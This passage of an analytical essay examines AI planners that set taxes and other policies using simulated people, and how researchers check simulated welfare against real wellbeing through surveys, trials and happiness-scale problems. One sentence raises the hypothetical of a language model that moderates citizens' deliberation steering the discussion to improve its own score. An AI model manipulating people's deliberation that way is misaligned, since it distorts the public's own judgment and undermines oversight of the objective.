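Koster and colleagues tested the planner on 40 groups of people and three simpler rules on another 120. One rule always divided the pool equally. Players tended to keep what they got, and the pool usually collapsed. Another rule based each player's share on what that player had last returned. People who received little could return only a little, so they fell into a poverty trap. In 60% of these games at least one person was still playing at the end, but in none of them were all four.

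Total earnings under the learned rule were about two and a half times those under the best of the simpler rules, which was based on past returns. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini index of about 0.2 instead of 0.4. The planner often excluded players who returned little, but only for a short time. Although it had no reward for equality, it seems to have reduced inequality because four active players sustain the pool better than one.

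The researchers then studied the learned rule and wrote a simpler one that people could understand. The simpler rule sustained the pool about as well, and players liked it more. The planner's score had no term for whether people understood or liked the rule, so it couldn't have led the planner to choose the simpler one. The researchers learned of the players' preference only by asking them.

### Letting agents vote on the score

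Zhang and colleagues propose Social Environment Design, a framework in which people vote on what the planner should aim for, rather than on policies. In each round, the agents report their preferences, and a voting rule turns these into a social welfare function. The planner then sets a policy to maximise it, and the agents live under that policy until the next vote. The planner's own preferences can also count in the vote, so the designer can still influence the goal.

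In the presentation slides *Social Environment Design (SED)*, the agents vote for the value of p in a power mean of their utilities. Setting p = 1 gives average utility, and lower values give more weight to the worse-off.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't require majority rule, so it could avoid some of the problems of Democratic AI. But agents that can foresee the results may vote for whichever score gives them the policy they want. In the two-worker economy, voting on the score would then be the same as voting on the tax. The 20-coin worker is best off with no tax and would vote for p = 1. The 10-coin worker is best off at 40% and would vote for p = −2 or lower.

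#### A vote that the designers wrote

The paper's example is a game in which agents pick apples. If they pick every apple in an area, none grow back there. The planner taxes the harvest in three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Each agent has a level of selfishness between 0 and 1, which sets how much it cares about its own apples compared with those of the agents around it. The planner maximises

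η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the agent with the fewest)

where η is the average selfishness of the agents. (This η has nothing to do with the one in isoelastic utility.) Zhang and colleagues describe this average as a simple voting rule, but the agents don't cast votes. The designers draw each agent's selfishness at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so η will usually be close to 0.5.

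Suppose one tax leads to 100 apples in total and 10 for the worst-off agent, and another leads to 80 and 22. At η = 0.5, the first tax scores 55 and the second 51, so the first wins. If the designers had drawn selfishness from 0 to 0.5 instead, η would be about 0.25 and the second tax would win with 36.5 to the first's 32.5, so changing the range would have changed the result of the agents' "vote".

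The rule also assumes that selfish agents want the highest total. A selfish agent with few apples would do better under a planner that looks after the worst-off, so in a real vote it might support the opposite of what the formula records. The paper is a research agenda with no experimental results, so it doesn't show how such a planner would behave.

When designers write the agents' preferences, a vote among the agents adds no information about what real people value, because it only turns the designers' assumptions into a score indirectly. The same is true of the elections in the LLM Economist, although the preferences there come partly from a language model. Such votes can still help test a voting procedure. A researcher could give a minority of agents unusual preferences and see which procedures give those preferences no weight.

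Real voters would make the idea more valuable. The slides suggest using human data only for the vote on the score, or having large numbers of people play the game and training simulated voters on their choices. They also raise the problem of checking whether welfare has improved when people's true utilities are unknown.

### Asking citizens what to maximise

Designers can also ask people directly. Tacchetti and colleagues describe studies that surveyed the people affected by a decision and combined their answers into an objective for an algorithm. The studies covered matching donations to recipients, choosing which patients should get a kidney first, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The same approach could set the score of a tax planner.

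The voting rule would then affect the result. Suppose five citizens rank three goals for a tax system. Three of them put total income first, the position of the worst-off second and equality third. The other two put the position of the worst-off first, equality second and total income third. If only first choices count, total income wins by three votes to two. The Borda count, one of the rules Tacchetti and colleagues mention, gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. Under that rule, the position of the worst-off wins with 7 points, against 6 for total income and 2 for equality. Planners trained on these two results could choose very different taxes, even though the citizens' answers were the same.

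Designers also have to decide whom to ask. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues showed that groups disagree about what a policy should achieve, so a sample with too many people from one group would change the score. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully, including by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do.

They also warn that training an AI system on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives. A citizen who ranks total income first might change their mind after hearing from someone who can't work. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models could help people find agreement through discussion before they vote. The designers would have to make sure the model didn't steer the discussion to improve its own score.

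## Checking simulated welfare against real wellbeing

Even if citizens agreed on what a planner should maximise, the planner's score would be misleading if policies affected simulated people differently from real ones. Researchers have compared simulated people with real people in several ways to test different things. Suppose a simulation predicts that night buses would raise welfare in a city.

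1. Acting: do the agents take the night bus about as often as residents do?
2. Reporting: do the agents rate their satisfaction as residents rate theirs?
3. Responding to policy: do the buses raise the agents' welfare as much as they raise residents' wellbeing?

Only the last question tests the planner's score directly, because the planner chooses policies by how much they change that score. Agents could ride the bus as often as people do and still have the wrong utilities, since different utilities can produce the same behaviour. Most of the available evidence is about how agents act or what they report.

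### Do agents act like people?

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested their taxes on people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. Players in groups of four collected wood and stone and built houses in a version of the simulated world. Each game lasted five minutes and covered ten tax years. Each player could play four games in random order: one with no tax, one with the US federal schedule, one with the Saez tax, and one with a fixed schedule that the planner had learned.

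The researchers had to simplify the world for human players. They switched off trading because no trading screen they tried was usable enough. In the simulation, a tax on the best builder had hurt the least skilled agents through trade, and this could no longer happen. Only building counted as labour, and the screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build that year. People still earned much less than the AI agents, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three so that all the brackets would be used.

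The first batch had 57 games and the second had 68. Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, and they attributed the low earnings to problems such as poor connections and inactive players. In the first batch, equality times productivity was higher under the planner's tax than under no tax. In the second, inverse-income-weighted welfare was higher under the planner's tax than under any of the three alternatives.

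The second result is more reliable because its statistical test compared whole groups. The test for the first batch treated every player as a separate observation, although the four players in a game share one outcome. Even so, the second batch had only about 17 groups (68 games at four per group).

Players also did things that the AI agents didn't, such as blocking others from resources or trapping them in corners. The planner's tax still did well, which is encouraging because a useful tax has to work even when people don't act perfectly sensibly.

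However, the trial provides little evidence about wellbeing because of how the researchers paid the players. Everyone got $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, at 6 cents per point of utility, so a player who wanted a larger bonus had to maximise the designers' formula. "Labour" reduced the bonus regardless of how tired anyone felt. In the exit survey, the researchers asked players about their strategy and anything they found confusing. The votes in Democratic AI were more informative about wellbeing because players could reject a rule however well it scored.

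#### Half a billion households

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) check simulated behaviour against real spending. They created 500 million synthetic household descriptions from survey data and ran 12 million of them through an experiment on borrowing for a large purchase. Their comparison with real spending covers only 1,060 urban households in China around the October 2018 tax reform, which raised the tax-free part of a monthly wage from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan.

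Several models each simulated these households from September to December, deciding every month how much of the available money to spend. Two were language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on financial survey answers. Others were rational agents that calculated the best plan, including one with isoelastic utility (η = 2) and uncertain income. To forecast the whole year, Li and colleagues added eight months at the household's earlier rate of spending. The households actually spent 99,301 yuan on average.

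| Forecast | Average error per household (yuan) | Average predicted spending (yuan) | Change in spending after the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model | 51,312 | 79,746 | −904 |
| Same spending as before | 52,421 | not reported | 0 by assumption |
| Rational agent, certain income | 53,128 | 92,840 | +250 |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 53,990 | 90,544 | +503 |
| Rational agent, uncertain income | 54,651 | 98,300 | +261 |

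The larger language model had the smallest error, but it was only 2% smaller than the error from assuming that nobody changes their spending. The average it predicted was also almost 20% too low. The rational agent with uncertain income nearly matched the actual average, but its forecasts for individual households were the worst in the table. Li and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of these households' records were used to develop the models, so even the larger model's small advantage is uncertain.

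A tax planner would rely most on the last column. The reform gave these households about 221 yuan more over the period (229 in the version with uncertain income). The model with the best forecasts predicted that they would cut spending by 904 yuan and save the money, while the other models predicted that they would spend more. Li and colleagues don't compare these predictions with a measured effect of the reform. In the survey records, households with more to gain from the tax cut increased their spending less, but the researchers describe this as an association. We therefore can't tell which model's prediction is correct, and choosing a model by its forecasting error wouldn't settle the question.

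Small changes to the set-up, such as the language of the prompts, also altered behaviour a great deal. In a separate test based on 207 survey records, Li and colleagues raised both the price of a desired purchase and the household's credit limit by half. With the same model and finances, simulated spending rose by 17,148 yuan on average when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. In the run with 12 million households, every one of the 2.4 million whose main decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase under both conditions. Li and colleagues want that pattern tested against older people's actual purchases before anyone uses it to forecast demand.

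### Do agents report what people report?

The most thorough recent test comes from Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew, a US polling organisation, created an AI twin for each participant in three of its surveys and asked both the same questions. It used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to generate the twins' answers. The surveys covered nearly 300 questions, mostly about politics.

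The twins had far more information about the people they represented than the personas in the LLM Economist do. Pew Research Center supplied each twin with details including its counterpart's age, income, religion, county and voting record, plus 71 answers from an earlier survey of political attitudes. A second model then wrote observations about the person from the viewpoint of a social scientist. Each twin answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers.

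Even so, the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. The error was 16 points for Republicans and those who lean Republican, 14 for Democrats and those who lean Democratic, and 15 for Black adults. Small samples of real people can't explain much of the error among Republicans, who are a large part of the panel, though they do make the figures for some groups less exact.

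| Answer | Real people | AI twins |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country (Democrats and leaners) | 45% | 86% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Know what the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |

On abortion, the twins were close to the overall balance of opinion, with 62% in favour of legality in all or most cases, compared with 60% of real people. However, they did not match the share of people with the strongest views. Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) also reports that the twins tended to avoid the ends of scales, although not on every question.

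A welfare score that relied on such ratings could miss the people in most need. Suppose a new clinic moves one resident in ten from the lowest satisfaction rating to the second lowest. If the simulated residents never give the lowest rating, their average won't change, and a planner will wrongly conclude that the clinic has no benefit.

#### When errors cancel

A planner can still compare two policies correctly if the error in simulated satisfaction is the same under both. If simulated people overstate their satisfaction by 12 points under each policy, for example, the planner will still choose the right one. But estimates of presidential approval suggest that the error may not stay constant. Real approval of Donald Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' estimate was 46% both times, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’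 questions* (2026). The twins' error therefore grew from 9 points to 12.

The comparison is a little unfair to simulated workers, because their prompts can describe a new tax, while the twins were asked about events that the model might never have encountered. But Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, gave their own simulated respondents live news and found that it didn't help. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Extra agents average out random differences between answers, but not the model's mistakes, which all the agents share. Morris and colleagues published the work through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Pew's independent results point the same way.

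The direction of the errors also depended on the model. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 produced a simulated public with more extreme opinions than Americans hold, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced one that was too moderate. Pew Research Center notes that asking a model directly for a population's overall answers is generally more accurate than polling twins one by one, but it used twins to see which people and questions the model got wrong. Simulated societies also need individuals, because each agent has to react to the policy.

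#### Questions about satisfaction

Pew Research Center reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or both came within 5 points on average on a question in its January survey about people's satisfaction with the way things are going in the country. This was one of the better results, and it gives some reason for optimism about simulated ratings. But a welfare score is supposed to measure how a person's own life goes, and someone can be content with their own life while unhappy with the state of the country.

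*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four leading models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts about them. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the higher satisfaction of richer and healthier people, but were less accurate for countries that appear less often in their training data. In a further experiment, they seemed to rely on similar wording rather than on understanding what the words meant. Giving them research findings from the underrepresented countries reduced the gap in accuracy, but it remained considerable.

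A planner for a poorly documented country would therefore have less accurate satisfaction ratings. Even a model that accurately predicts higher satisfaction among people with higher incomes could be wrong about whether an extra $1,000 would make a given person more satisfied. Some of the difference may come from health, education or family circumstances that raise both income and satisfaction.

#### Knowing the individual

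Agents based on long interviews have produced the most favourable results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents predicted answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80 of 100 answers, their agent would predict about 68 correctly. Agents given only a person's demographic traits reached about 71% on the same measure.

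*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much weaker match. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The average correlation was 0.20, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal data.

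Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Accuracy can be high when most people give the same answer, even if the agent has no information about the individual. In Li and colleagues' test of survey answers on household finance, always choosing the most common answer to each question was right 71.8% of the time. Their own trained model reached 74.6%, but none of the other 13 models in the full test beat that rule. Several of those 13 did better than the rule on a second measure, which gives more credit for predicting uncommon answers.

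The questions also differ. Many General Social Survey questions cover settled attitudes that a person might reveal in two hours of conversation, while the 19 studies included new topics such as hiring algorithms. A planner's agents have to judge policies that nobody has lived under. That task seems closer to the 19 studies, which were the harder test. If the planner needs only the average response, individual errors matter less, as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

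#### Asking people whether a rating sounds right

Designers sometimes ask people to check an agent's satisfaction rating instead of giving their own rating. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to decide what to build on plots in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. One of the five equally weighted parts of the planner's reward is the satisfaction of a resident, a property developer and a government department. GPT-3.5 plays all three, grading each plan from poor to very good and giving reasons.

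To check these judgements, the researchers consulted professors of urban planning and ordinary residents on 50 samples. They report exact agreement in 84% of cases with the professors and 86% with the residents. They also give Cohen's κ (the Greek letter kappa), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The professors had a κ of 0.80 and the residents 0.82. Both are high, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

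The researchers say, however, that they asked people whether they endorsed the reasoning behind the model's statements. It's easier to accept a sensible reason than to arrive at it independently. Someone might agree that a plan with two clinics and a large park meets daily needs, then move in and find the park noisy at night. The check supports the claim that GPT-3.5 gives reasons people find plausible, but it can't test whether the plan would satisfy its residents. Fifty samples are also too few to show how often the model fails in unusual cases.

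A model whose ratings usually match people's can also miss serious omissions. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues had two language models and six people rate how faithfully written personas matched the data behind them. The models' scores were within one point of the human average in 94% of comparisons. Li and colleagues then removed facts from some of the personas. One model, GLM, lowered its score in all 24 cases, but DeepSeek did so in only two. A judge like DeepSeek could agree with people about ordinary plans but fail to notice when a plan leaves out a hospital.

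### Does a policy change simulated and real lives alike?

To test whether simulated agents respond to a policy as people do, researchers need a simulation and a real experiment that change the same thing. Studies of basic income come close to this. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a simulated society of more than 10,000 language-model agents that work, shop, travel and talk to one another. In one experiment, agents who received an unconditional $1,000 a month spent more than agents without the payment and scored lower on a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression. *AgentSociety* presents the agreement between its simulations and real experiments as evidence that the agents capture human behaviour.

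OpenResearch, a US non-profit organisation, ran a large trial of the same kind of payment. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the effects on health in *Does Income Affect Health?*

| | AgentSociety | OpenResearch trial |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000 a month | $1,000 a month, compared with $50 |
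| Place | Simulated population modelled on Texas | Texas and Illinois |
| Recipients | Every agent | 1,000 adults on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 at the start |
| Measure of mental health | Depression questionnaire | Mainly stress and mental distress |
| Result | Lower depression scores | Improvement in the first year that faded by the second |

The amounts match, the places overlap and the measures are related, but a fall in stress isn't the same as a fall in depression. The trial also gave money to a small number of people, so it can't show what would happen to prices and wages if everyone received it.

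Duration is the most important difference. A simulation that measures mental health only once, soon after the payments start, could match the first year of the trial but miss what followed. To match the whole trial, the agents' mental health would have to improve and then return to roughly where it would have been without the money.

The usual utility formula wouldn't reproduce that pattern either. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who received the larger payment worked a little over an hour less per week, and that their earnings fell by much less than the payment. They had more money and more free time while the payments lasted, so an isoelastic utility function with a disutility term for labour would give them higher welfare throughout, even after the improvement in stress had disappeared.

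Someone who trusts the formula could say that mental distress is only one part of wellbeing. The recipients could still buy more and had more time to themselves, and most would surely have refused to give the money back. The trial can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what to measure.

Differences between richer and poorer people can be a poor guide to the effects of extra income. For physical health, Miller and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as those differences would suggest. A language model that has learned from text that richer people are healthier could easily overestimate the health benefit when it plays someone whose income has just risen.

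#### Predicting experiments

Language models can predict some effects well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials of 70 survey experiments in the United States and asked how participants would respond. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The predictions were just as accurate for experiments whose results hadn't been published when the model was trained, so it couldn't have memorized them.

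This is much better evidence about responses than a match on average opinions. But survey experiments usually change what people read and then ask a question a few minutes later. A tax or a basic income changes people's lives over years, and they may adapt to it. AgentSociety also lacks the protection of unpublished results, which language models can't have seen in training. Its models may have been trained on reports of earlier basic-income trials, many of which found better mental health, so its agents could be repeating that finding.

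Researchers could remove that doubt by publishing a simulation's predictions before a trial begins. They would also need trials of more than one policy, because a planner has to rank alternatives. A simulation that correctly predicts the effect of $1,000 a month might still be wrong about whether $500 for everyone is better than $1,000 for the poorest half.

### Which wellbeing?

Even a perfect trial would not settle which measure of wellbeing the simulation should match, because the measures can disagree. Surveys may ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole or how they felt yesterday, while economists often prefer to look at people's choices.

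Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that Americans' overall ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their daily mood stopped improving at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later collected reports of how people felt at random moments and found that mood kept rising well above that income. In 2023, Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint analysis with Barbara Mellers, which found a plateau only among the least happy people. A planner's tax on incomes above $75,000 would have seemed almost harmless by the 2010 mood data, but more harmful by the later data or by people's ratings of their lives.

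People don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and two other economists asked people to compare pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that left time for 6. On average, people chose the option they predicted would give them greater wellbeing 83% of the time. In the remaining cases, a simulation that matched their choices would not match their predictions of what would make them happier.

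#### Reading the scale

Averaging satisfaction ratings raises a further problem, described by Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Survey answers such as "very happy" can be put in order, but they don't show how much happier one answer is than another. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on the numbers a researcher assigns to the answers. Suppose everyone is "pretty happy" under policy A, while under policy B 45% are "very happy" and 55% are "not too happy". If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, A has the higher average (2 against 1.9), but if "very happy" is scored 4, B does (2.35 against 2).

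| Numbers for "not too", "pretty" and "very" happy | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 2.35 |

A is better if the steps between happiness levels are equal, but B is better if the step from "pretty" to "very" happy is twice as large as the one below it. We can't tell from the survey which assumption is right.

Sometimes one policy has at least as many people at or above every answer on the survey scale as another, so its average is at least as high whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the answers. Bond and Lang argue that this still doesn't show that people are happier on average under that policy. People who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are, so a policy with fewer "very happy" people could still have the higher average if those people were happier than the ones who gave that answer under the other policy.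 The standard statistical models handle this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Unless the curves have exactly the same spread, stretching one end of the underlying happiness scale can reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible. They also found evidence that different groups use the survey scale differently.

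In *Robust ranking of happiness outcomes* (2022), Chen, Oparina and colleagues suggest comparing medians instead of averages, because stretching the happiness scale can't reverse a comparison of medians. But the median doesn't reflect how badly off the people at the bottom are, which many planners are supposed to care about.

In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik question how plausible the reversals are. They argue that many of them require people to use the scale very unevenly, with some steps far larger than others, while the available evidence suggests that people use it fairly evenly. This seems a fair answer when the difference between two groups is large, but a mildly uneven scale could be enough to change the result when the difference is small, as with the rise from 2.57 to 2.69 in the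 simulated residents' daily scores in Beijing.

Disagreements about how to measure real wellbeing hardly matter when a policy improves life satisfaction, mood and the options people choose. They matter when a policy improves one and worsens another, because a designer could then pick whichever measure agreed with the simulation. Naming the measure before running the comparison would prevent that.

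### What reviewers conclude and what governments do

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews research on societies of language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies rely on someone's impression that the agents are believable. In their assessment, even the most rigorous checks fail to show that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. They also think language models may worsen the old difficulties of simulating societies, because it's hard to see why a model produced a given behaviour.

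Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think researchers can work on the problems, which include bias, too little variety among agents and poor performance in new situations. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration that researchers will follow up by collecting data from people. A planner would need a much stronger endorsement, because it treats the simulated result as its final score.

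Governments appear to use simulated people in a way that is closer to this exploratory role. Singapore, for example, has used them to test public messages. A language model's record on short survey experiments gives some support to that use, and officials can also test a message on a few hundred residents before sending it out. If the simulated readers were wrong, the agency would have to rewrite the message. A tax schedule based on the same kind of evidence could take years to show its effects on people's lives, and a trial on a few hundred residents would miss its effects on everyone else's wages and prices.
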